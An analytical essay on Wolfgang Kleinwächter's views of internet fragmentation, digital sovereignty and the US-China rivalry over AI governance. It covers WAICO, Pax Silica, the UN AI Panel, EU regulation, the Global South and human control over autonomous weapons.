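# Wolfgang Kleinwächter on great-power rivalry and the fragmentation of AI governance

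## Who Kleinwächter is and how he explains the division of the internet

Wolfgang Kleinwächter is a German scholar of internet policy and professor emeritus at Aarhus University in Denmark. He has taken part for more than twenty years in the institutions he writes about. His field is internet governance, the rules and technical arrangements by which governments, companies and engineers run the network and regulate what people do on it. In recent years he has asked the same questions about artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that rivalry between the United States and China and a wider turn to "digital sovereignty" obstruct worldwide rules for AI, though he thinks governments can still find some common ground. He first developed most of this argument about the internet.

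He was a member of the UN Working Group on Internet Governance, which prepared a definition of the field for a UN summit in 2005. Much of his later work was with ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. His author page on CircleID, a news and opinion site for the internet industry, lists five years on the committee that selects many of ICANN's leaders, including one as chair. According to the biographical note under CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2025*, he then sat on ICANN's board from 2013 to 2015 and was special ambassador for the NetMundial Initiative from 2014 to 2016. That initiative followed a conference in São Paulo where governments and private groups agreed on principles for running the internet. He also joined the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of experts that called on states in its final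 report to leave the "public core" of the internet alone.

All these bodies practise or defend multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, technical experts and civil society all take part in making rules. ICANN is the purest case, since governments there have no vote and their advice does not bind the board. The idea gained diplomatic acceptance at the UN World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, which the UN reviewed in December 2025 under the name WSIS+20. The Tunis meeting also created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN gathering, open to everyone, that discusses problems but does not negotiate agreements. Kleinwächter is a committed advocate of the multistakeholder model and a former ICANN board member, so readers should allow for bias when he says that ICANN works well.

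### Two worlds, as he saw them before 2020

He has published an *Internet Governance Outlook* on CircleID at the start of every year since 2013, so his views can be dated. The first came out a few weeks after a UN conference in Dubai where states had quarrelled over telecommunications rules and the internet. He wrote that the world was falling into a "cold war model", with two ideas of how to organise the internet as incompatible as fire and water. He reprinted the passage in *Internet Governance Outlook 2022* (2022). The one change he saw was that specialised agencies had handled these quarrels in the 2010s, while by the 2020s presidents and prime ministers were having them at summits. DENIC's *Q4/2021* summary, from the series of reports he contributes to the blog of Germany's domain registry, likewise describes internet governance as having changed from a technical problem with political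 implications to "a political problem with a technical component".

The word "fragmentation" leaves unclear what would divide if the two camps drifted apart. Buckridge, writing for the blog of Europe's regional internet address registry, complains that people who want to prevent fragmentation must first agree on what they are preventing. Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter (2016) made one of the better-known attempts to clarify the term in *Internet Fragmentation*, a background paper for the World Economic Forum. They distinguished three kinds. In technical fragmentation, systems can no longer exchange data reliably. State policies cause governmental fragmentation, and business practices such as closed platforms cause commercial fragmentation.

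His own essays use a looser pair of terms, calling the internet an "unbordered space" and states "bordered places". He credits the contrast to the sociologist Manuel Castells, who expected the first to replace the second. Kleinwächter agrees that the unbordered space exists but thinks the bordered places have remained. *Internet Governance Outlook 2017* has the clearest example of the two existing together. In October 2016 the US government handed its oversight of the internet's central naming and numbering functions to ICANN's international community. A month later China adopted a cybersecurity law that tightened state control over the network inside its territory.

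In the same essay, he warned against reading this as a contest between democracies and dictatorships, writing that there are "hierarchies in networks and networks in hierarchies". His list of governments with strong national internet laws includes Hungary, Poland and the United Kingdom alongside Russia and Iran. He also observed that some Western governments support multistakeholder rule-making only for technical matters.

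### The Clean Network dispute

The conflict between Washington and Beijing produced two opposing initiatives in the summer of 2020. On 5 August the US State Department launched the Clean Network, a programme to keep Chinese companies out of the supply chain for digital services. Fidler, of the US Council on Foreign Relations, describes it as an earlier initiative on 5G mobile networks plus five further "lines of effort", with targets including telecommunication networks and app stores. On 8 September the Chinese foreign ministry responded with a Global Initiative on Data Security. Between those dates, both foreign ministers toured Europe to seek support. Mike Pompeo spoke in Prague and Wang Yi spoke in Paris.

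Kleinwächter's *Internet Bifurcation* (2020) is a close reading of those speeches. Pompeo had spoken of building a "Clean fortress" around citizens' data, which reminded Kleinwächter of Churchill's 1946 Iron Curtain speech. He asked whether a "digital iron curtain" would now split the internet into two worlds. He found the Chinese text softer and in places good. It rejected backdoors in products and mass surveillance of other states, and it borrowed wording from the EU and from the Global Commission, to which he belonged. But he objected to its omissions. The initiative listed the duties of states but not the rights of individuals, so a government could sign it and keep watching its own citizens. It also called for an "open, secure and stable" internet but left out "free" and "unfragmented".

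The essay also contains his other recurring contrast, between "win-win" cooperation and "zero-sum games", in which one side gains only what another loses. He develops it most fully in *Internet Governance Outlook 2024* (2024), where he argues that the internet grew because a connection benefits the people at both ends. When engineers linked the American ARPANET with networks across the Pacific and the Atlantic in the early 1970s, the users of each network could reach more people and nobody lost anything. Trade policy now follows zero-sum logic. His example, from *Internet Governance Outlook 2023* (2023), is the smartphone, which contains about 30 raw materials from about 20 countries. A government that forces production home can call it a victory, but its own people pay more for worse service, and he suspects that the poorest countries will pay the most.

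This argument shows that separation is expensive, a point for which Kleinwächter likes to cite the political scientist Karl Deutsch, who said that politicians can do anything but somebody always pays, sometimes years later. It doesn't show that states will therefore cooperate. Kleinwächter knows this, because he quotes at length from an essay in which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that states that depend on each other are tempted to use the dependence as a weapon and cannot escape it either. He also concedes that the networks which brought mutual benefit have brought "a new level of vulnerability".

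### Does he expect the network itself to split?

In the autumn of 2020 Kleinwächter was still writing as if the whole internet might split. Four months later, in *Internet Governance Outlook 2021* (2021), he was more exact, distinguishing a lower layer, the technical functioning of the network, from an upper layer, the use that people and states make of it. He introduced the paper to an ICANN mailing list (January 2021) as "more pessimistic", but it is rather reassuring about the lower layer, which "remains unfragmented". The split into two camps, which he calls bifurcation, is growing on the upper layer. He saw a silent agreement among all sides, despite their quarrels, to leave the root servers, domain names and IP addresses alone, since everyone needs them, and he thought ICANN was no longer a target.

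He later named the two levels the "transport layer" and the "application layer", terms that engineers use more narrowly. In his essays, the transport layer includes the whole shared technical core: the domain name system, the addresses, the root servers and the common protocols. The application layer includes the services that run on top and the laws that govern them. He describes this layer as "One World, 193 Jurisdictions".

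Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 strained the silent agreement. Five days into the war, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Multilateral internet* (2023), Ukraine's deputy prime minister Mykhailo Fedorov asked ICANN to disconnect Russia, including its top-level domains, such as .ru. Computers use the master list on the root servers to find where to look up addresses with each ending, so removing .ru would gradually have made .ru sites unreachable by name for anyone who relies on that list. Ukraine also wanted the registries to stop giving IP addresses to Russian users. ICANN refused, citing its duty to stay neutral.

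Kleinwächter sided with ICANN. He wrote in the 2023 outlook that deleting a country from the root would open a Pandora's box and end the internet as we know it. He compares the core resources to air, which can be clean or polluted but is never Russian or Ukrainian. The case is hard to square with the expectation that the danger comes from autocracies, because Ukraine, the country under attack, wanted to use the root as a weapon, and most of the people who ran the root sympathized with Ukraine.

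After the invasion, Kleinwächter described the network as he had before, but he was less confident that it would hold. In January 2022, weeks before the war, he warned that everybody would lose if geopolitical conflicts reached names and addresses, but he called distrust of ICANN and its sister bodies unjustified. In May, in *World Economic Forum Davos 2022* (2022), he described fragmentation through national laws and closed platforms as "unstoppable". He placed it on the application layer and said that things would turn critical if it broke through to the layer below. In January 2023 he still wrote that the transport layer "is unfragmented and not splintered", but he added that idealists had once hoped a universal network would produce universal rules, while realists now feared that divided rules would break the universal network. Later that year, according to his author page's summary of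 his essay "Fragment or Not Fragment", he called it increasingly an open question whether the one internet would survive the 2020s.

Kleinwächter doesn't predict a technical split, though he thinks one is possible and less remote than he once did. He doubts it will happen because of Metcalfe's law, the rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of the number of its users. By that rule, dividing a network into two equal halves would halve its total value. He points to substitutes that failed or remained marginal: an alternative root in the 1990s that attracted too few users, a French naming system for connected devices, and a Chinese proposal for a "New IP" protocol. Names ending in .eth, which run on a blockchain outside ICANN's root, had about a million registrations when he wrote, compared with five billion people using the ordinary system.

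The record since then supports his main point, with some reservations. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) found one year into the war that Russia's decoupling from the global internet "has not materialized". But ICANN was not the only organization under pressure in 2022. *Runet's Critical Juncture*, a Stanford University analysis, describes how large backbone companies, which carry long-distance traffic, announced plans to stop serving Russia or came under pressure to do so. CFR also reports that an undersea cable backed by Google and Facebook had to go around Chinese territory after the US government objected. Backbones and cables do not fit obviously into either of Kleinwächter's two layers, because they are neither laws nor domain names. A network can keep a single set of protocols while its physical routes divide along political lines.

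Censorship is another difficulty for Kleinwächter's account. He says that a state which blocks foreign sites isolates a group of users and pollutes the application layer, but does not fragment the infrastructure. That is consistent, and it may be the right description for an engineer, but a user behind the block will hardly notice the difference. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the IGF's policy network on fragmentation treats fragmentation of the user experience as a separate dimension, alongside the technical layer and the governance bodies. By that definition, the internet was already fragmented when Kleinwächter said it was not.

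The 2025 outlook contains the most direct evidence that a state might one day cut itself off from the global internet despite the harm to itself. He reports that in December 2024 the Russian communications regulator tested in three regions how to disconnect. He doesn't discuss what this means for his two layers. At the end of the essay he names a "splinternet" as the worst case, but describes it as a place where human rights are ignored and the stronger win. Elsewhere the word means an internet broken into national or regional networks that no longer work together freely, and he had used it in roughly that sense in his own Davos report. By 2025 he seems more worried about lawlessness on a connected network than about the network breaking apart.

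### Digital sovereignty, and what he heard in Munich

Kleinwächter does not reject digital sovereignty, a state's claim to control the networks, data and technology on which it depends. In the 2023 outlook, he writes that national sovereignty is and will remain a fundamental principle of international law, and that the early internet pioneers were under an illusion when they thought cyberspace would escape it. He accepts that governments have the main responsibility for internet public policy, provided they consult the other stakeholders. In 2021 he called it "understandable" that India, with its huge home market, wants digital sovereignty. He prefers the version that Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, gave in a 2019 speech at the IGF, which he quotes in *Internet Bifurcation*. She said it meant that individuals and societies can decide for themselves how to shape the digital transformation,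 and she expressly excluded protectionism and censorship.

He thinks sovereignty becomes dangerous when it turns into self-sufficiency or control over citizens. No country can make everything itself, and the attempt reminds him of the Middle Ages, when Germany alone had more than a hundred small states whose rulers all wanted to manage on their own. He also fears that the internet's shared technical core could suffer once every state claims its "national segment". In the 2017 outlook he offered a rough test, the "do-not-harm" principle, which requires anyone acting on the internet to consider the effects on third parties and the whole system.

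The test leaves much undecided. He found some Indian policies understandable, including laws requiring companies to keep data in the country and measures to protect domestic industry. But the Davos report a year later lists data localisation among the causes of fragmentation. Perhaps he would say that a policy can be both legitimate and harmful. That is true, but it gives a government little guidance on where to stop.

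The concept hardens in his reports from Munich, where the Munich Security Conference and a smaller cybersecurity conference meet each February. *Bad News From the 2025 Munich Security Conference* (2025) warns that "the rules of geo-political conflicts" will govern cyberspace and that military and civilian uses of the network are becoming hard to tell apart. He says private companies own 90 per cent of the infrastructure and equipment needed for global military surveillance, so it is no longer obvious whether a general or the head of a satellite company makes the final decision. The multistakeholder model depends on trust between such partners, and he found that trust missing.

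A year later he thought the model was in question. He writes in *Munich Cybersecurity Conference 2026* (2026) that speakers at that year's meetings still wanted to work with companies and engineers, but only as the government's subordinates, with the government "in the driver's seat". He adds that this is what digital sovereignty means, which is very different from Merkel's definition. Ieva Ilves, an adviser to Ukraine on cybersecurity, told the audience that sovereignty needs more top-down than bottom-up decisions, and he saw many people nod. A British general said that those who play by the rules will lose. Ermert reports in *MCSC*, an article for the German technology site heise, that American, British and German military representatives also said defence alone is no longer enough.

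The ministers, generals and intelligence chiefs at the two conferences are not a fair sample of opinion on how to run the internet, since one would expect them to prefer top-down control. The 2026 report offers better evidence in what governments had done. The United States had withdrawn from three organisations that bring states and private groups together, including the Freedom Online Coalition, which defends human rights on the internet. The UN's WSIS+20 review had reaffirmed the multistakeholder approach only two months before, but Kleinwächter noticed that many governments interpreted it in their own way. Autocracies have long regarded the approach as a Western Trojan horse. He now found resistance in democracies too, in their interior and defence ministries, police and intelligence services.

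## How he reads the United States, China, the EU and the Global South on AI

Kleinwächter's comparison of the powers on AI begins with two government plans from July 2025. On 23 July Donald Trump presented *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* at the White House. On 26 July the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, presented an *Action Plan on Global AI Governance* at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Kleinwächter compared the two plans in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment from July to September 2025* (2025), and much of his later writing about both governments builds on that reading.

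### The United States

The American plan has chapters on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. The innovation chapter is about training workers and removing rules that slow developers down. Kleinwächter says it puts opportunities first and risks only afterwards. The infrastructure chapter deals with data centres and chips. In the diplomacy chapter, the administration wants the rest of the world to adopt American models, hardware and standards. Trump explains why in the foreword, where he argues that AI could change the global balance of power, so the country must hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

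The US administration criticises international bodies that discuss AI, including the UN, the G7 and ICANN. It complains that too many of their efforts favour "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have used some of them to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. ICANN's inclusion is surprising, since American governments had supported its multistakeholder model for more than twenty years.

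CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2026* quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, telling the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control" of AI. He went further in New Delhi in February 2026, at the fourth of the AI summits that Britain started at Bletchley Park in 2023, arguing that an obsession with risk becomes a pretext for bureaucracy and that central control in the name of safety makes it more likely that somebody will use AI for tyranny.

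This argument is stronger than the word "dominance" suggests, because nobody yet knows which rules AI needs. A world regulator would have to negotiate them among 193 governments, many of which spy on their own citizens, and a mistake would bind everyone until the next round of negotiations. A single country can drop a bad rule much faster. Other countries also don't have to wait for the UN to have their own AI, because Kratsios offers allies the chance to "build their own sovereign AI ecosystems with secure American technology". The weak point is the claim that these ecosystems would be sovereign. Digital sovereignty usually means ending dependence on another country's goodwill, but a country that builds on American chips and models still needs Washington's goodwill for the next generation of both, even if it can run its systems at home.

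Only the United States and Paraguay voted against when the General Assembly appointed the UN AI Panel in February 2026. The panel, formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, consists of 40 experts who report on the evidence about AI. In DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026* (2026), Kleinwächter gives 146 votes in favour and two abstentions, but his count deserves some caution. He wrote in a later report that Ukraine voted against because of a Russian panel member, whereas the Ukrainian delegation stated that it had abstained.

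The US government objected that the UN should concentrate on peace and security and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" new technologies. Since the panel cannot regulate anything, the objection makes more sense as a worry that scientific reports could later lead to shared norms, and those norms to a claim of authority.

Kleinwächter thinks the United States now joins international projects only as far as they serve its interests, and that it treats the other G7 countries more as a market for American companies than as partners in a common Western policy. He does see some movement. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in June 2026* (2026) covers an executive order in which Trump again rejected bureaucratic regulation but accepted that advanced AI raises national security problems that call for coordinated action. In the same month the United States backed a G7 text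 in favour of open-source AI. American companies are also friendlier to the UN than their government is, and Microsoft, Google and Meta have shown interest in the UN's AI initiatives.

Some American analysts doubt that staying away is in the country's interest. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that setting standards strengthens a country's technological lead and gives its companies an edge abroad. They see Chinese diplomats using UN meetings for this purpose. If they are right, American absence helps China. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, also expects China to gain influence in international organisations, but adds that these organisations may themselves lose influence. The United States is in effect counting on that loss.

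### China

Kleinwächter found no "China First" in the Chinese plan. Its 13 chapters are about solidarity, cooperation among equals, open-source software and helping developing countries build their own AI. The Chinese government also wants states to remove "technology barriers", presumably American export controls above all. It supports the UN AI Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly UN meeting that discusses the panel's reports. At the Security Council in September 2025, vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned the "high fences" that he said Western countries were building to keep their dominance.

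This case is attractive to poor countries, which have no seat in the G7 but have the same vote at the UN as the United States. A country that can download an open model and adapt it to its own languages does not have to rent one from a foreign company on that company's terms. Beijing can also point to practical steps, such as the agreement it signed with the African Union in September 2025.

Kleinwächter found that the plan leaves out freedom of expression and mass surveillance, though it covers the protection of personal data, the environment and bias in algorithms. He had found the same gap in China's data security initiative in 2020.

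In the 2026 outlook, he judges overall that China follows "a more cooperative strategy" while leaving no doubt that it wants to lead. He thinks that it fundamentally relies on its own strength and its own companies, just as the United States does. The five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026 supports this view. By his summary, the plan aims to make China the leading AI power by 2030 and to have its companies export more to the Global South, the developing and emerging countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. He also quotes an Atlantic Council study of China's "Digital Silk Road", the programme under which Chinese firms build networks abroad. According to the study, the programme has expanded from cables into standards, training and AI diplomacy, partly because Chinese industry has too much capacity and limited access to rich markets.

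"Just as the United States does" overlooks one difference. China wants to lead on AI but still takes part in a forum where others can outvote it, while the United States voted against the forum's scientific panel. China gives up little by taking part as long as the UN bodies only discuss and report. The two governments voted alike on a question closer to their own weapons. In December 2025 both opposed a General Assembly resolution calling for human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons, as did Russia, France and Britain.

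### WAICO and Pax Silica

The most disputed Chinese proposal was for a new organisation in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In the autumn of 2025 Kleinwächter took it for a multistakeholder body and reported that leading Chinese AI companies wanted to join. He wrote that the proposal reminded observers of the 1990s quarrel between the United States and the UN's telecommunications agency over domain names, which ended with the founding of ICANN. By January 2026 he was less sure what the organisation would be. He thought it might have both state and private members, or might be "an NGO under the control of the Chinese party leadership".

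The second possibility was plausible. In March 2026 a World Data Organisation, legally a non-governmental association, opened in Beijing. About 200 people from 40 countries attended, but its founders published no charter or list of members. Its secretary-general, Yang Jie, had been chairman and party secretary of the state-owned operator China Mobile. In DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), Kleinwächter still called WAICO a non-governmental organisation and complained that its statutes, membership and mandate were unclear a year after the announcement.

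Two weeks later, governments founded the World AI Cooperation Organization by treaty. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026) describes a nine-page text that 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July. The research institute CEIAS, in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), gives the same date and number and places all the signatories in the Global South. Kleinwächter's list includes Russia and Serbia along with Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Venezuela, so CEIAS's description is not quite right if his list is accurate. He counted 38 members by the end of August, none of them Western. The members promise to follow the principles of the UN Charter and to help developing countries build independent AI infrastructure.

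WAICO is an ordinary intergovernmental organisation, which was neither of the possibilities Kleinwächter had raised in January. The treaty gives companies, engineers and civil society no role. By the standard he applies to internet bodies, this is a serious defect and a step back from China's 2025 plan, which spoke of "inclusive governance platforms".

WAICO is also in tension with what some of its members had said before. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, whose members include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called the UN the only fully inclusive framework for AI and warned against splitting the discussion among other forums. A year later Brazil, Russia and South Africa joined China in WAICO, a new forum. They could reply that WAICO is meant to give practical help and leaves the rules to the UN, a claim that can be judged by its first projects.

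Kleinwächter writes that commentators see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led group. The State Department set up Pax Silica to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy through chips to data centres, among what it calls trusted partners. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign, and India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates also belong. In March 2026 the department added a $250 million fund to attract American private investment to AI projects in developing countries, so the two groups compete for some of the same governments.

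The dates do not fit the commentators' story well. China proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica was founded, so the idea cannot have been a reply to it. Pax Silica may still have given China a reason to hurry the treaty along, or other countries a reason to sign it. Kleinwächter's summer 2026 report puts the founding of Pax Silica in 2024, but he had correctly dated it to December 2025 a few months earlier. *Who moves next in the global AI race?* (Yurieva, 2026) confirms the December date.

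Yurieva also distinguishes the two groups by focus, describing the American one as a coalition around infrastructure and the Chinese one as a coalition around governance. By her count, Pax Silica had 24 signatories by June 2026. She thinks some countries may end up in both groups. A government that wants American chips and Chinese training programmes has no obvious reason to choose between them unless Washington or Beijing forces it to.

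### The European Union

The EU has long influenced other countries through its regulations. Its market is so large that foreign companies follow its rules to sell there, and many find it simpler to follow them everywhere. Other governments copy the laws. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". Kleinwächter starts from her picture of the United States and China as the main digital players and the EU as the regulatory power, but writes in the 2026 outlook that the effect "will not work anymore as in the past".

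One of Kleinwächter's two pieces of evidence is the Digital Omnibus, a package that loosens parts of the EU's data protection law and of its AI Act, the first comprehensive binding law on AI. He reads the package as a signal to the Trump administration. Tech Policy Press' *Global Digital Policy Roundup May 2026* (2026) lists a provisional agreement between Parliament and Council on the AI part in May, and that part took effect in July 2026.

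His other evidence is American pressure. Trump has promised to retaliate if the EU punishes American technology companies under its digital laws, and in June 2026 he threatened a 100 per cent increase in tariffs against European governments that favour a digital tax. Such threats have worked before. The international tax agreement of 2021 was to make large companies pay at least 15 per cent tax everywhere. In 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American groups from parts of it, and by January 2026 the other participating states had accepted the exemption. Kleinwächter asks who will want an exemption next.

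This is good evidence that the EU now faces more serious consequences for regulating American companies, but weaker evidence that the Brussels effect is fading. Stronger evidence would be companies that no longer apply EU rules outside Europe, or governments that have stopped copying them. Kleinwächter gives no examples of either, and he remarks in passing that China still borrows European approaches to regulation, without the human rights safeguards.

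The retreat is also partial. The Omnibus did not change the laws on digital markets and digital services, the two that Washington dislikes most, and he expects open conflict over them. EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen denies that the package amounts to deregulation. Chatbots in the EU must now tell users that they are machines, and creators of deepfakes must label them.

Meanwhile, the EU has turned towards building its own technology. In June 2026 the European Commission adopted a "Tech Sovereignty Package" with proposed laws on chips, cloud services and AI. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, argued that Europe cannot depend on others for the technology that keeps its hospitals and power grids running. Two weeks later Germany and France signed a declaration that defines digital sovereignty as the ability to develop, use and control technology independently. They insisted they did not mean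 protectionism.

Investment figures give less reason for confidence. Yurieva reports that European private equity and venture capital firms invested $6.8 billion in European AI companies in 2025 and $6.21 billion in American ones. Foreign firms own much of the AI infrastructure now being built in Europe. The EU also joined Pax Silica in the same month as the sovereignty package. eco's *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week* (2026), a bulletin from the German internet industry association, shows that the Americans had been pressing for this since at least the spring. The Commission says that membership and sovereignty are compatible. Perhaps they are, but the EU is now trying to reduce its dependence on American technology while belonging to an American-led supply chain.

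### The Global South

At the New Delhi summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, made the boldest claim on behalf of the developing world when he argued that governments should treat AI as "a global common good". He said that some countries and companies regard AI as a strategic asset to develop in secret, while India believes that it benefits the world only when people share it. He also argued that if code is open, millions of young programmers can make it safer and better.

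India's own policy is more mixed than Modi's speech. India wants to become a leading AI power and expects a trillion-dollar digital economy. It has also joined Pax Silica, whose members treat chips and computing power as the kind of strategic asset that Modi criticised. This need not be hypocrisy, since a country can share its code and still need a reliable supply of chips, but it does mean that India's idea of AI as a common good does not fully extend to hardware.

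African governments talk more about dependence. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in April 2025* (2025) covers a summit in Kigali where they agreed on an "Africa First" approach, planned a $60 billion AI fund and declared that the continent must not become a supplier of raw data for rich countries. They hope to skip a generation of technology by training young people and powering data centres with Africa's renewable energy. Many also distrust the AI partnership run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and fear "digital neo-colonialism". They prefer the UN, where seven of the AI panel's 40 members are African.

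Kleinwächter reports that Africa produced only about one per cent of the world's AI research in 2025, and that half of its 170 data centres are in Egypt, South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya. The Biden administration had planned to mobilise $800 million for digital development on the continent, while Trump's action plan gives Africa no particular role. American companies still invest there, competing with Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese firms. He adds that many authoritarian African governments are especially interested in Chinese surveillance software, which their citizens may not welcome.

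The Gulf states have the money that African governments lack. Saudi Arabia invested more than $10 billion in AI in 2025, and the crown prince chairs its AI authority. The United Arab Emirates made AI a compulsory school subject that year and has since set up a single agency for AI and data that reports to the prime minister. The Saudi digital minister told a UN meeting in December 2025 that something is wrong when developers train 90 per cent of large language models in only one language.

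Kleinwächter concludes that the voice of the Global South is getting "louder and louder", and he counts India, Brazil, Indonesia, the Gulf states and the African Union among the "emerging digital empires" that want a say. Judging by his own numbers, "empire" seems too strong a word for the African Union. Countries as different as Saudi Arabia and Kenya also do not form a bloc, and they have much of their new influence because Washington and Beijing are both courting them.

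### "My country first"

Kleinwächter calls the common pattern "my country first". Governments discuss AI at more and more international meetings, but the major powers rely on national strength. The Americans say so openly. He thinks the Chinese take the same approach behind cooperative language, and he sees European sovereignty and "Africa First" as signs of how far the habit has spread. Russia also fits the pattern, as Vladimir Putin said in May 2026 that the country's existence depended on keeping pace with AI.

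Governments use the slogan in rather different situations, however, and it need not be an obstacle to common rules in all of them. The United States can do without common rules because it has the leading companies. An African government that says "Africa First" is trying to get into a market it fears being shut out of, and it would gain from common rules if they gave it access.

Kleinwächter has not given up on cooperation. In DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2025*, he finds "both confrontation and cooperation" in the AI debate. About 90 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the EU members, signed the New Delhi summit's declaration, though he admits that they could do so because it commits them to nothing specific. More detailed texts from the summit drew far fewer supporters. A framework for sharing trusted AI tools, for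 example, had 19. AI was also on the agenda when Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. They signed no agreement on it, but their governments set up joint boards for trade and investment, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in May 2026* (2026).

He values the WSIS+20 review most as an example. Governments objected to 55 of the 127 paragraphs, and two late drafts failed to win consensus. On the last night they agreed that any government could state its objections before the decision if it did not ask for a vote. The United States had signalled that it would ask for one, but decided not to after leading American technology companies wrote to the State Department in support of the multistakeholder approach. Kleinwächter calls the result the lowest level at which governments could agree, but still counts it a success because the process can continue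 until relations improve.

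## The shared rules he asks for

Kleinwächter wants governments to start from agreements they already have, a more modest request than his criticism of the great powers might suggest. In April 2026, during consultations on the first Global Dialogue, he sent the UN a short statement, which he later published in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*. He asked for everyone to agree on what "AI governance" means and for two UN bodies to exchange liaisons, who would follow the other body's work and report back.

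### A definition before the rules

He complains in the statement that different players use "AI governance" to mean different things. In DENIC's report for April to June 2026, he observes that many of them mean regulation. The definition matters because a government that rejects regulation could still accept joint testing or technical standards if these also counted as governance.

His model is the 2005 definition of internet governance. The first WSIS meeting, in 2003, left the term undefined and set up a working group that included him. Its 40 members argued over a narrow definition, limited to domain names, addresses and protocols, and a broad one that also covered cybersecurity, the digital economy and human rights. They chose the broad one, and governments adopted it in Tunis. It describes internet governance as the work of governments, companies and civil society, "in their respective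 roles", on shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that shape how the internet develops and how people use it.

Kleinwächter finds three elements in this definition and wants to keep them all for AI. The first is the multistakeholder approach, because he thinks governments, companies, engineers and civil society cannot manage AI alone. If a single group dictated the rules, he warns, the result could be "political tyranny". (Two months earlier in New Delhi, Kratsios had cited the same fear as a reason to reject global governance altogether.) The second is sharing, which includes open-source software, open data and transparency. The third is a "holistic approach", in which rule-makers consider the technology together with its political, legal, economic and ethical effects.

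The idea of sharing has broadened since 2005, when the Tunis text used "shared" to describe principles and rules. Kleinwächter says that sharing was in the internet's DNA, and the internet's basic protocols are open, but the governments in Tunis did not ask anyone to publish source code. A company can keep its AI model secret without violating the definition they adopted.

He concedes that AI differs from the internet in two ways. First, the risks are higher and now political, whereas 25 years ago people worried mainly about the technical security of networks. He cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who said at Davos in January 2026 that AI is a knife that can make other knives, which will escape human control. He also cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has compared AI regulation to the rules that give cars brakes and steering wheels. Kleinwächter concludes that AI needs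 many more rules than the internet, whose daily operation governments could safely leave to engineers and ICANN. Second, AI can now act with far less human involvement, whereas an institution always stood behind the internet's servers and registries, even where some procedures ran automatically.

These concessions make the three elements harder to keep. Cars have brakes because governments required them, without giving manufacturers an equal vote. If AI needs regulation of that kind, governments will have a final say that they never had at ICANN. Openness is also hard to combine with a focus on risk, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Kleinwächter doesn't say which should take priority. He might answer that companies and engineers can help draft laws that only a parliament can pass. That would be reasonable, but it is a weaker form of multistakeholder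 governance than the one he defends for domain names.

He leaves the wording of the definition to "the panel", presumably the UN AI Panel. The Panel has 40 members, as the 2005 working group did, but the working group had instructions to write a definition and included government representatives. The Panel's job is to assess scientific evidence. Governments could easily ignore a definition they had no part in writing, and so could the many computer scientists and businesspeople who think AI needs its own new principles.

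### Human control over decisions to kill

Kleinwächter's firmest demand is about weapons. His example is a weapon that recognises a face, identifies the person and decides on its own to kill. For such decisions, he writes, "there has to be a human in the loop". He bases this demand on the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a basic principle of humanity.

In June 2025 Kleinwächter moderated a discussion of autonomous weapons at the IGF in Norway. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records that Vint Cerf, one of the internet's inventors, opened it by pointing out that computers have been part of weapon systems since the early computer ENIAC made ballistic calculations. That summer Kleinwächter, Cerf and 32 others from 21 countries signed the *Potsdam Call on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They timed it to the 80th anniversary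 of the Potsdam Agreement and of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and modeled it on Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's 1955 manifesto against nuclear war.

The full text is in CircleID's *Learning from History* (2025). The signatories accept that autonomous weapons differ from nuclear ones, since an army can aim them at particular targets. They worry that losing "meaningful human control" could make governments quicker to use force and allow destruction on a scale that existing law cannot handle. They ask world leaders to keep humans in charge of life-and-death decisions. They say they are not naive about war, and point out that hostile governments still agreed on disarmament in the 1960s and 1970s.

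That precedent is more encouraging about reaching a political agreement than about verifying it. Satellites could count missile silos, but they can't detect whether a drone's software requires a person to approve its strikes, and the drone's owner can change that software overnight. The signatories also don't define how much control would be "meaningful". They include academics from Beijing and Stanford, but nobody from a Russian institution.

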